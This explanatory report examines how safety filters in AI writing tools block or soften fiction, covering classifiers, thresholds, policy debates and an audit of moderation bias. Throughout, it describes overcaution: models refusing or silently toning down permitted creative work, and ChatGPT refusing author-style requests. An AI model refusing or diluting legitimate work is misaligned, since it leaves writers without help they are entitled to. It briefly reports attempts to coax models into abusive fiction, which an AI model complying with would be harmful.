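# Safety Filtering and Expressive Range in AI Writing Tools

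## How writing tools filter text

An AI writing tool drafts, continues, edits or translates text with a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. Examples include general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and software for novelists. Most commercial tools contain safety filters, which are meant to stop harmful text such as harassment, terrorist recruitment material or directions for building a bomb. These filters also stop some fiction, memoir and comedy, because a story about cruelty uses many of the same words as real abuse. Developers, researchers and writers disagree about how strict the filters should be. They disagree partly over values and partly over facts, such as how often filters make mistakes and how much they narrow a writer's expressive range, meaning the subjects, viewpoints, vocabularies and styles the writer can produce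 with the tool.

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the available controls into changes to the training data, controls inside the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. The paper is about image generators, but the division fits text well enough. For example, a novelist might ask a chatbot for a scene of racist abuse, narrated by the man who suffers it. The abuser's dialogue has to be racist to be believable, and any of the three types of control can make the request fail.

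### Inside the model

Filtering can start before a model is trained, when developers remove material from the text it will learn from. Hao and colleagues note that a model may then be much less able to produce material of that type. Removing every page dense with slurs will exclude a good deal of racist ranting, but unless the sorting is very fine, it will also exclude some oral histories, court testimony and novels. A novelist using the model isn't told about these removals. If the model writes an abuser as vague or strangely polite, the novelist can't tell from the output whether it lacked relevant training text or simply wrote badly.

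Developers next use preference training to tune the model towards replies that human or AI raters prefer. If raters prefer a courteous refusal to a page of racial abuse, the model becomes more likely to refuse requests that look like the ones they rated, such as the novelist's. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The model generates such a refusal the same way it would have generated the scene, so a reworded request can get a different answer.

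Preference training can also lead a model to soften a scene. The customer "says something hateful", and the narrator moves straight on to how it felt without quoting the remark. This is harder to notice than a refusal because many good writers would also leave the words out.

OpenAI publishes its models' intended behaviour in a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic trains its models to follow a set of principles it calls a constitution, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents. These documents affect how a model responds to a novelist by guiding its training and testing, not by intercepting requests as a filter does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour, and separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults,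 which a user can change by asking.

That distinction determines whether it helps the novelist to explain herself. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) made the ban on hateful content, including slurs, a hard rule, with an exception for depictions "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts. A victim's own account is hardly objective, and the exception does not mention fiction, although the same edition's rule on erotica and gore does allow for artistic contexts. The rules therefore do not clearly cover her request, and the response depends on the model's training. The sample replies suggest what she might get. When a user requests a sex scene on a train, the model should state that it cannot write explicit material and then supply a tamer version. She would have a better chance if she wrote the abuse herself and asked for grammar corrections, because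 the same edition let the model edit disallowed text that the user had supplied.

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec more than once since then. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the edition of 29 October 2026 is newly arranged around five values. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and concluded in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the order of authority among instructions is fundamentally unchanged.

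A writing tool may fail to produce a scene even when its rules plainly permit it. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from its own document. Training lags behind revisions, sometimes produces the wrong behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every case. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. That last failure seems likely with a literary scene of racist abuse, because the scene has so much in common with the abuse that training is meant to suppress.

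### Around the model

Separate programs check the text that goes into a writing tool and the text that comes out. Each is a classifier, a model that scores or labels text as allowed or not allowed. Some are guard models, language models that developers have trained or prompted to check text for another model. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) audited five moderation services, including the guard model Llama Guard.

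A request classifier checks each prompt before it reaches the writing model. If it marks a novelist's prompt as harmful, she sees a stock refusal instead of the model's response. Hao and colleagues give the example of a filter that checks prompts for racial slurs. Such a filter would flag a prompt that specifies the slur her villain shouts, even though the speaker is a villain. Developers can also change a filter much faster than they can change a model. Refiltering data or retraining takes time and money, so a developer who needs a fix this week will probably add or adjust a classifier.

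Even if the request passes and the model writes the scene, including the slurs, a classifier can still remove the reply. Proebsting and colleagues describe this as a final filtering step that works automatically, without the human reviewer who might look at a doubtful post on a social network. The classifier scores the scene, not the request, so a mild instruction such as "make the customer crueller" can pass every earlier check and fail here. The novelist may see an error instead of the reply or, if the tool displays words as the model produces them, half a scene that appears and then vanishes.

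In 2024, ChatGPT users saw a filter act late in the process when the chatbot stopped with an error instead of producing certain names, among them David Mayer and Brian Hood. The programmer Simon Willison, passing on reporting by Benj Edwards, pointed out that OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, was unaffected, so the block was in the consumer app and not in the model. Many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, according to Willison in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, so the block had little to do with preventing abuse. The episode shows that two products running on the same model can treat the same sentence differently.

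Repeated filtering can also affect the novelist's account. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the safety layers beyond the model, and a user whose requests keep triggering filters may get a warning or lose access. Losing access halfway through a novel about racism would be more serious than losing one scene.

### Scores and thresholds

Some of the services that Proebsting and colleagues tested return a simple flag, and others return scores, sometimes one for each category such as violence or sexual content. A higher score means the text is more likely to break the rules. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the tool blocks text.

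Suppose a threatening message to a neighbour scores 0.90, the novelist's scene scores 0.80, and another scene from the same book, in which the abuser rants for a full page, scores 0.93. With the threshold at 0.85, the tool correctly blocks the threat and passes the first scene, but it also blocks the second, which is a false positive (acceptable text that a filter blocks). Raising the threshold to 0.95 lets the second scene through, but also the threat, which is a false negative (harmful text that a filter lets through). Lowering it to 0.75 blocks all three.

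No threshold classifies all three texts correctly, because the harmful one scores between the two harmless ones. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. To reduce both, a classifier would have to score the threat above both scenes, which would require it to account for who is speaking, to whom and why.

Layering several filters, as OpenAI does in what it calls "defense in depth", involves the same trade-off. If three filters each miss 5% of abusive requests, and their errors are independent, only one abusive request in 8,000 gets past all three. But if each also blocks 2% of harmless requests, together they block nearly 6%. Real errors are not independent, since the words that set off one filter tend to set off the next, so layering catches less abuse and blocks fewer harmless requests than these figures suggest. Still, each added filter catches some abuse that the others missed,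 while also blocking some stories they would have allowed.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

When abuse is rare, a filter with low error rates can still block mostly harmless requests. In a hypothetical example, a tool receives 1,000,000 requests for dark fiction, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 950 abusive requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

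The cause is the base rate, the share of requests that are abusive. Harmless requests outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1 in this example, so the filter flags far more harmless requests than abusive ones, even though it catches most of the abuse and wrongly flags only a small share of harmless requests. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows show a stricter and a more lenient threshold. All three rows use invented rates.

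| Threshold | Abusive requests stopped | Abusive requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |
| Middle (95%, 2%) | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 95% |
| Lenient (80%, 0.5%) | 800 | 200 | 4,995 | 86% |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one stops 40 more abusive requests but blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or roughly 750 harmless requests for each abusive one. Going from middle to lenient allows 14,985 more harmless requests and 150 more abusive ones, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on what the abusive requests would have led to, but the table counts every false negative equally, whether it is a nasty limerick or a working recipe for a nerve agent.

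The result also depends heavily on the base rate of abuse. If one request in ten were abusive, the middle filter would stop 95,000 abusive requests and 18,000 harmless ones, and only 16% of its blocks would be mistakes. Concluding that most of what a filter blocks is harmless therefore requires an estimate of how common abuse is, as well as the filter's accuracy.

If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, a novelist who sends 200 such requests while writing a book should expect four wrongful blocks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 98%. A system that issues account warnings based on the number of blocks will therefore tend to warn people who write a lot of dark fiction, whether or not any of it is abusive.

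If 100,000 of the harmless requests come from one group of writers, and the filter wrongly blocks 4% of those but still 2% of everyone else's, the group loses 4,000 requests instead of 2,000. The overall false-positive rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%, which a developer watching that rate could easily dismiss as noise. Proebsting and colleagues expose such gaps by dividing a group's false-positive rate by the overall rate. This report calls the result the speech suppression ratio, and in this example it is about 1.8.

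These figures count only blocked requests. They leave out scenes in which the model toned down an abuser, because those requests are logged as successes. A classifier's false-positive rate therefore measures only one layer of filtering, and the damage the model itself does to a text has to be tested differently.

### Refusals with other aims

Some refusals novelists meet are unrelated to abuse. In July 2026 ChatGPT began refusing to imitate more named authors. On 15 July the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots, based on 35 responses, in which ChatGPT declined to imitate living writers but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July the technology site Ars Technica was getting refusals for Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway as well, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026). Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*,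 reported that when the magazine Fast Company asked for John Steinbeck's style, ChatGPT refused and then, unprompted, wrote a 750-word Depression-era story with some of his general qualities. Hajdari added that describing an author's style without naming the author might still work.

The motive appears to be legal risk. OpenAI faces several copyright suits from authors, and its rival Anthropic agreed to settle another for $1.5 billion. US copyright law protects particular expression, not style, though a very close imitation can still infringe. In Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, the reporter asked for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, and the chatbot replied that her works were "still under copyright". The Next Web took this to mean that OpenAI had changed the restriction from living authors to authors still in copyright. Dickens,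 who died in 1870, does not fit that reading. A chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is also weak evidence of company policy, because it is generated text like the rest of its output. OpenAI did not respond to Ars Technica's request for comment, and The Next Web found no rule about imitating prose style in the Model Spec then in force.

In the No Latency audit, Perplexity also refused to imitate living authors, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini complied without any. All of these models could evidently do the task, so the differences come from the companies' product choices.

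Refusals to imitate Steinbeck's style and refusals to depict racist abuse look much the same to the user, who gets an apology and a milder substitute, but they need different remedies. A classifier that perfectly distinguished abuse from a story about abuse would leave all the author-style refusals in place, and a survey that counts both kinds together will overstate how much safety filtering restricts writers. A novelist who asks for a scene of racist abuse in Steinbeck's style could run into either limit, and she can find out which by removing his name and trying again.

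## Four positions on what a writing tool should block

Almost nobody in this dispute wants a writing tool that has no limits or one that refuses every dark story. The writers' organisation PEN America's early report *Speech in the Machine* (2023) listed both online abuse and censorship among the threats to free expression that generative AI might worsen. A filter can therefore protect free expression or damage it, and people disagree about which it mostly does.

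Child-safety groups and many US attorneys general want tools to block firmly. Free-speech organisations want tools to give writers latitude. Developers mostly hope to filter more accurately, which would remove some of the need to choose between the two. Several researchers on language and identity doubt that one limit can suit every community, so they would let limits differ. These positions overlap, and people at OpenAI have said things that support all four.

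### Block firmly

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (September 2025) describes how some people try to get sexual material about children out of ChatGPT. Some try to "coax the model into writing fictional stories" about abused minors. Others set up a sexual role-play and upload real abuse images as part of the plot. OpenAI says it bans the accounts in both cases and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when it finds apparent abuse material.

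The general argument is that anyone can type "this is for a novel", and if those words made a tool produce text it otherwise refuses, everyone who wanted the text would type them. Some text also does the same harm in any context. A bomb recipe works just as well when a character in a thriller recites it, and a threat written as dialogue still frightens an ex-wife if someone sends it to her.

Supporters of firm blocking also point out that children use these tools. In August 2025, after reports that Meta had approved chatbots that engaged in romantic role-play with children, 44 US attorneys general wrote to Meta and a dozen other AI companies. They wrote that companies must "see children through the eyes of a parent", according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys General warn tech giants not to harm kids with AI*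 quotes their demand that companies "err on the side of child safety", which for a filter means blocking uncertain cases. They put this duty on the companies because the companies can see what users are doing as it happens, which makes them "the most immediate line of defense", as quoted in Quartz.

A second letter, from 42 attorneys general in December 2025, extended the concern to adults in crisis. It listed deaths, including those of a 14-year-old and a 76-year-old. The attorneys general asked for safety testing before release, recall procedures and clear warnings, and objected to companies using residents as "guinea pigs", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

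Both letters are mainly about chatbots that talk to vulnerable people, but a general chatbot also helps novelists draft chapters. A teenager's romance with an invented character is, in form, collaborative fiction, so a rule strict enough to stop it will probably also block some novelists' work.

Written erotica raises a different concern, about dependence. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, called on OpenAI to drop its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. Its executive director, Haley McNamara, spoke of "real mental health harms from synthetic intimacy" (NCOSE, 2025). OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January 2026. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would inevitably get around the age checks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing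 advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. If the advisers are right about dependence, the harm comes from the user's relationship with the chatbot, even if no individual sentence is objectionable. The same page could affect a lonely user and a romance novelist quite differently.

The remaining argument is about hate. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) wrote that hateful and threatening output can harm the people it targets, make such material seem normal, contribute to radicalisation and supply text for others to spread. Supporters of firm blocking add that people who meet contempt for their own group in a writing tool may stop using it, so an unfiltered tool would also narrow the range of people who write with it. This argument is most convincing when nobody asked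 for the abuse, as when a gay teenager requests a school story and gets a page of slurs. It is much less convincing for the novelist from earlier, who asked for the slur because her narrator heard it.

Critics answer that firm blocking restricts the wrong people. The sharpest version of this argument comes from the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, which campaigns on both child protection and free expression. In August 2026 the fiction site Wattpad banned stories "created primarily for sexual arousal", and Keisha D (2026), in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal*, argued that nobody can measure whether a story fits that description. Writers faced with a vague rule cut intimacy from their work in advance. Keisha D also expects moderators to flag "queer relationships, trans narratives, and stories exploring sexual trauma" as gratuitous before they flag a heterosexual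 romance. Wattpad publishes stories rather than writing them, but the same reasoning applies to a filter in a writing tool. If this reasoning is correct, strict filters silence some of the people the argument about hate is meant to protect.

Supporters of firm blocking can reply that allowing an abusive request can do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. In the earlier table, the strict threshold blocked about 750 more harmless requests than the middle one for each extra abusive request it stopped. If a writer spends ten minutes rewording after each wrongful block, that comes to 125 hours spread over many people, which would be a small burden compared with a death prevented. But that total depends on the ten-minute estimate, which is far too low for a survivor who gives up on her memoir after the third refusal.

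### Give writers latitude

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) call companies' safeguards "both natural and necessary" in a report on chatbots and expression for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They ask whether companies define the limits clearly and keep them proportionate.

They take their standard from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that binds states. Companies are free to ignore it, though Google, Anthropic and Meta have publicly committed themselves to human rights standards. Under Article 19 a restriction on speech has to pass three tests, which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues adapt to AI companies:

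- Legality: the company has published a rule precise enough for a user to know in advance what it forbids.
- Legitimacy: the rule serves a recognised aim, such as protecting other people's rights or public order.
- Necessity: the company has chosen the least intrusive measure that works, and the restriction is in proportion to the aim.

The legality test for hate speech rules has four questions: whom does the rule protect, what harm is it meant to prevent, which kinds of content does it cover, and is anyone exempt, such as a journalist reporting on hatred? A novelist would want the answers before spending a month on a book about racism. Google's policy mentions possible exceptions for "artistic considerations", but Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave it no credit for this because the policy doesn't explain clearly how Google would decide.

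Calvet-Bademunt made a related argument in a 2026 position paper on rules against disinformation, saying that AI usage policies work in practice as "a form of private speech governance". This matters more as word processors and email programs adopt models from the same few companies. A novelist can change publishers if one finds her book distasteful, but if she changes writing tools, the new one may run on the same model.

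Another argument for latitude is that a draft hasn't been published. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guide to separating criminal incitement from speech that is merely offensive, lists six factors to weigh: the social and political context, the speaker's status, any intent to incite, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. The scene of racist abuse raises serious concern on content but little on nearly all the others, because its only reader asked for it and doesn't want to incite anybody. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues note that chatbot exchanges, unlike social media posts, are often not public, but they conclude only that it's uncertain how far the usual standards apply.

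Caroline De Cock, a policy consultant, goes further, arguing in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* that restricting a chatbot interferes with thought as well as speech, because talking to one is like "jotting down thoughts in a notebook". The comparison is only partly right. When a chatbot composes abuse, its developer helps produce the text, while a notebook's maker has no part in what its owner writes.

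That difference also complicates the old principle that depicting something does not endorse it. Readers accept that a novelist can write a convincing racist without being one, but it is less settled whether a company can claim the same distance from its chatbot's villains. One anonymous user on OpenAI's forum thought it could, arguing in *Guardrails are too restrictive* that a chatbot playing a character "isn't taking the position but is roleplaying someone taking it". A forum post carries little authority, but the reasoning seems sound for a scene inside a story. It is weaker for a speech with no story around it, which someone could post as it stands.

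The need for testimony may be the strongest reason for latitude. A survivor who cannot repeat what her abuser said can tell readers only that it was bad. Keisha D accuses lawmakers of erasing the difference between a photograph of real abuse and a story by a survivor "processing their trauma", and writes, "Abuse requires an actual victim. Fiction, by definition, has none." Jeremy Malcolm, of the same centre, wants the law to make that distinction. His *Drawing the line* (2025) proposes keeping the term "child sexual abuse material" for records of an actual crime against an identifiable victim. Malcolm also argues that policing imaginary material draws resources away from real children. He cites an Australian novelist who faces, over a book whose characters are adults, the same charges as people who distribute recordings of child rape.

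Researchers who study abuse material dispute the idea that it is harmless if no child took part in making it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes how synthetic material may help offenders groom and coerce children, make exploitation seem normal, desensitise users so that they seek out more extreme content, and weaken whatever keeps some people with a sexual interest in children from offending. Some of the harms it lists, such as the renewed abuse of known survivors, apply most obviously to images, but desensitisation and normalisation could plausibly apply to text.

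A defence based only on the lack of a victim covers the survivor's novel, but it equally covers role-play on Chub, a site whose most popular scenarios involved text-based child pornography, according to Fortune. Chub's founder defended the site by comparing it to Archive of Our Own, a respected library of fan fiction. Distinguishing the novel from the role-play requires asking what each text is for, but a commenter on De Cock's article objected that writing tools can't tell whether someone is exploring a viewpoint or asking in bad faith.

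Malcolm replies that there is "no empirical support" for the claim that fictional sexual material encourages abuse. This directly conflicts with *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, at least where the paper's argument extends to fiction. Malcolm adds that speech should not be criminally punished merely because it tends to encourage crime, quoting the US Supreme Court, whose authority is limited outside the United States.

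But Malcolm's argument is about prison. Malcolm would leave the wider social concerns that taboo material raises to educators, public-health professionals and "trust-and-safety practitioners", the last of whom decide what a company's filters block. OpenAI could accept everything in *Drawing the line* and keep refusing the same stories. A writer who wants to challenge the refusal itself has to rely on the tests from Article 19, which require less than many writers would like: a clear rule, a stated reason, and the mildest measure that works.

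### Filter more accurately

Developers tend to treat the conflict as an engineering problem. In their view, most wrongful blocks happen because a classifier flags words without accounting for their context. If a filter blocks a murder mystery because it contains a murder, that is an error nobody at OpenAI or Google intended, and better training might fix it.

A filter that caught as much abuse as the middle threshold in the earlier table, but wrongly blocked as few requests as the lenient one, would let through thousands more harmless requests than the middle threshold does. Supporters of firm blocking and supporters of latitude could both welcome that.

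AI companies also describe their work as reducing refusals. Google said it had trained Gemini 2.5 "specifically to reduce refusals" of benign requests, as Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues record. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 would more often answer an ambiguous request in general terms than refuse it, and Meta advertised fewer refusals on contested political and social topics. OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that focuses on whether the reply is safe and relies less on refusing suspicious requests. All these statements date from 2025 and concern older models. The companies also said little about fiction in them, and a model that is more willing to debate immigration may not be any better at writing villains.

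More accurate filters would also serve people who want firm limits. OpenAI's account of child exploitation describes "context-aware classifiers", backed by human experts who review only flagged conversations. Such classifiers could also distinguish a survivor's story from a pretext, if the difference shows in the text.

A user's purpose often doesn't show in the request. Suppose the novelist and a man with a grudge against his neighbour both ask for a page of racist abuse from one shopkeeper to another. The novelist wants it for a chapter, while the man intends to put it through his neighbour's letterbox. Their requests could be worded identically, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell them apart. The Techdirt commenter made the same point about bad faith, and it limits what a more accurate filter can achieve.

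One reply is to give the classifier more context. With the whole manuscript, or six months of conversations, it could detect that the novelist has been building a plot and that the neighbour's name keeps coming up in the man's other messages. De Cock would presumably dislike having a notebook scanned for signs of bad intent, and a memoirist might dislike it even more. Another is to stop guessing at motives and make the output safe whoever receives it, which is roughly what safe-completions attempt. That works well for a chemistry question, where a general answer satisfies the student and is useless to the poisoner. For the novelist, an answer that is safe to give anyone is likely to be a softened scene that summarises the abuse and omits the shopkeeper's words.

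A classifier's accuracy also depends on labels, and somebody has to decide which labels are right. OpenAI forbids stories that sexualise minors, while Keisha D holds that fiction has no victim. Given a perfect summary of the same story, they would agree on what it contains but disagree about whether a tool should write it. A better classifier would therefore only enforce one side's rule more reliably.

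Developers can answer that such cases are a small part of the problem. If most wrongful blocks are mistakes that nobody would defend, fixing them would remove most of the frustration and leave a much smaller disagreement about values. They may well be right, but that depends on how many blocks are mistakes by the company's own standards and how many the company intended.

### Let limits differ

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for the right label at all. Solaiman and colleagues, a large group from universities and AI companies, wrote that norms differ so much by culture, region and language that "there is no standard for what constitutes sensitive content". They added that there is no "view from nowhere" from which a developer could set one. A company that believes its filter is neutral has probably built in the norms of its own staff.

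Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt, are the clearest case. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied how Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women judge such words in social media posts. They argue that a single approach to reclaimed language can "further suppress marginalized voices", because it assumes that everyone in a community finds the same uses acceptable. Acceptability also changes over time. They note that the b-word now appears in the names of restaurants and lip balms, while the f-word for gay men, common in mainstream entertainment in the early 2000s, has since become much less acceptable. A fixed list of blocked words would have been wrong about one or the other for most of that period.

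Their argument goes against the usual way of building a classifier. Developers pay annotators to label examples as hateful or acceptable, and often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose ten gay men read a line of dialogue in which one friend calls another by the slur, and six find it affectionate while four find it hateful. The majority label is "acceptable", and the developer discards the four dissenting votes. Ten different people might vote the other way, but the classifier would still be trained as if the question had one answer. Chance and colleagues treat the disagreement as information about the word and the people judging it, rather than as noise.

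If no single answer exists, the obvious remedy is to let people choose their own. This looks easier in a writing tool than on a social network, because a chatbot's reply has one reader, who can say what she is prepared to read, while a network has to make one decision about a post that thousands of people may see. The Model Spec already provides part of the means to do this by distinguishing hard rules from defaults. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same argument when he defended the plan to allow erotica for adults, saying that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

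Letting communities decide is harder, and the best objection to it comes from the research that supports it. Members of a group may disagree about a slur, and it is then unclear who should set the group's limit. Suppose a council of Black writers votes to keep the n-word out of a shared tool. A Black novelist who needs the word for her grandfather's dialogue would be no better off than she was under OpenAI's rule, though she might find the decision easier to respect. Chance and colleagues accept that people from the targeted group "do not guarantee consensus", and open their paper with the writer Jabari Asim's remark that struggles over such words become "intensely personal conflicts". They ask for flexible definitions of hate speech that communities help to shape, but they don't ask for any community to have a veto.

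It may be better, then, to let each writer decide what the tool blocks, which avoids the question of who speaks for whom, but the objections to latitude still apply. Someone who wants to harass a neighbour will pick the loosest setting, and so will a curious 13-year-old. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers expected minors to do this. A setting that depends on identity, such as one that allows only members of the targeted group to use a slur, would also require proof of identity or trust in what the user claims.

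Supporters can reply that every tool would still block sexual material about children and instructions for weapons, and writers would adjust only the other limits. Most people on all sides could accept this in principle, but they would disagree about how strict the fixed limits should be. The attorneys general would want them to protect a child who has lied about her age, while Keisha D would want them loose enough for a survivor to tell her story.

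### Where the facts come in

No experiment will settle whether a story that harms no one can be wrong in itself. But every position also relies on claims about how filters behave and what people do with writing tools, and its supporters would have to revise it if those claims were false.

The argument that firm blocking protects minorities depends on how filtering errors are distributed. If filters wrongly block stories about some groups more than others, firm blocking burdens people its supporters mean to defend. If the errors are spread evenly, Keisha D's objection is much weaker. The same question applies more narrowly to reclaimed slurs and dialect, where it also matters how far members of a group agree on which uses are hateful. Strong agreement would give developers something definite to train towards, while little agreement would strengthen the case for letting limits differ.

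How much harm a wrongful block does is also a factual question. Writers can report whether a refusal delays them ten minutes or makes them drop the subject. They may be less able to report effects that occur without a refusal. If a model's training leads it to flatten a writer's voice or soften her villains without visibly blocking anything, neither a more accurate classifier nor a looser threshold would fix that. Better filters can resolve most of the conflict, as some developers expect, only if this effect is small.

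The argument for firm blocking holds only if abuse is common or severe enough to justify restricting everyone else. The rarer abuse is, the larger the share of a filter's blocks that are mistakes, as the earlier arithmetic showed. So the argument depends heavily on how much abuse arrives as creative requests, and on whether framing a request as fiction gets people anything they couldn't get by asking directly.

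The other questions are about remedies. Can a classifier that uses context reduce both kinds of error, or does helping novelists also give abusers new ways to get around it? If tools let writers choose their own limits, do the people who need those settings get them while children are kept out, or does everyone who wants the loosest setting claim to qualify?

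## Whether filters block stories about some groups more

Keisha D expects moderators to cut queer stories before heterosexual romances, while supporters of firm blocking expect strict filters to protect minorities. Proebsting and colleagues tested part of this by running more than half a million texts through five moderation services and counting how often each service flagged an acceptable text. Almost all the services were especially likely to wrongly flag texts about non-Christian religions, but some texts about men and white people also fared badly, and the results for LGBT stories are mixed.

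### How the audit worked

All five services were 2024 versions. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments for toxicity. Google Cloud and OpenAI each offer a general moderation classifier, and OpenAI also runs its classifier on ChatGPT's replies. Llama Guard is Meta's guard model. The fifth service was Anthropic's general model, Claude, given a short example prompt telling it to answer ALLOW or BLOCK. A small software company might build something similar in an afternoon, so the Claude results are weak evidence about the filters on Anthropic's own products.

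Four of the seven datasets contain a total of 543,859 short texts, including online comments, tweets, and posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. The other three contain 23,722 texts of the kind people might ask an AI to write. Most are film plots and synopses of television episodes, and the rest come from a test set that OpenAI published for its own filter.

To count wrong flags, researchers have to know which texts are acceptable, which usually means paying people to read them. For films and television, Proebsting and colleagues used age ratings instead. AI companies require users to be at least 13, so the plot summary of a film rated PG-13 or milder should not need blocking. The summary of an R-rated film may or may not be harmless, so the researchers left R-rated films out of their count of wrong flags. A film of the novelist's book, with its page of racist abuse, might well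 get an R rating, so the audit isn't evidence of how filters treat stories like hers.

The researchers sorted texts into nine overlapping groups: women, men, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disability. They sorted by subject, not by author, so a hostile comment about Muslims and a Muslim woman's account of her own wedding both count as non-Christian content. The audit therefore can't show how filters treat a group's own ways of speaking, such as dialect or the reclaimed slurs that Chance and colleagues studied.

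Human readers had already labeled most of the comments with the groups they mentioned. For three of the smaller datasets, Proebsting and colleagues instead searched for words from Wikipedia's lists of slurs and slang, along with neutral terms. They checked this method against the human labels and reported accuracy of at least 93% for every group, but high accuracy is easy to reach when few comments mention a group. Only about 6% of the comments in the check were about white people, so a program that never applied the label "white" would have been right 94% of the time, the same as the word search. The lists also include the name Ann, which can mark a text as being about women, Black people and white people at once.

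### What a ratio of 5.05 means

OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 15% of acceptable texts about men in the film, television and test-set material, compared with about 3% of all acceptable texts in that material. The speech suppression ratio, a group's false-positive rate divided by the overall rate, was 5.05 for these texts, the highest pooled ratio in the audit. It is based on 72 wrong flags and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.09 to 6.16, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

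Perspective and Google Cloud return scores instead of flags. For these services, Proebsting and colleagues took each text's highest score in any category, found the median for the group's acceptable texts, and divided it by the median for all acceptable texts. A high ratio here means that a typical acceptable text about the group scores higher than usual, which doesn't mean that anyone blocked it.

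A filter can also have a higher ratio for a group while wrongly flagging a smaller share of its content. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 20% of all acceptable online comments and about 44% of those with non-Christian content, a ratio of 2.19. On the film and television material, the ratio was about twice as high, at 4.35, but the filter wrongly flagged only about 13% of acceptable non-Christian content.

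The ratio also leaves out missed abuse, which the audit did not measure. A filter that blocked every text would have a false-positive rate of 100% for every group and a perfect ratio of 1. Someone choosing a filter for a writing tool would also need to know its false-positive rate and the share of abuse it catches.

### Which groups fared worse

The table gives the ratios for the three services that returned flags. "Stories" means the film, television and test-set material.

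| Subject of the text | OpenAI, comments | OpenAI, stories | Llama Guard, comments | Llama Guard, stories | Claude, comments | Claude, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| White | 2.04 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Non-white | 1.35 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| Christian | 1.23 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
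| Non-Christian | 2.19 | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Straight | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| LGBT | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.28 |

Every group scores above 1 on OpenAI's flags for stories because many texts belong to no group, and those texts had fewer wrong flags, which pulled the overall rate down. Comparing each minority with its counterpart is a better test of whether filters treat minorities worse.

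Religion shows the clearest gap. Non-Christian content has a higher ratio than Christian content in every column, and on stories the confidence intervals don't overlap for any of the three services. Proebsting and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each label while holding the other labels, text length and text type constant. An acceptable text about a non-Christian religion had between 3 and 5.5 times the odds of being wrongly flagged, depending on the service. Non-Christian religion was the only group for which all five services showed suppression. But comments made up 96% of the texts, so the regression mostly describes comments.

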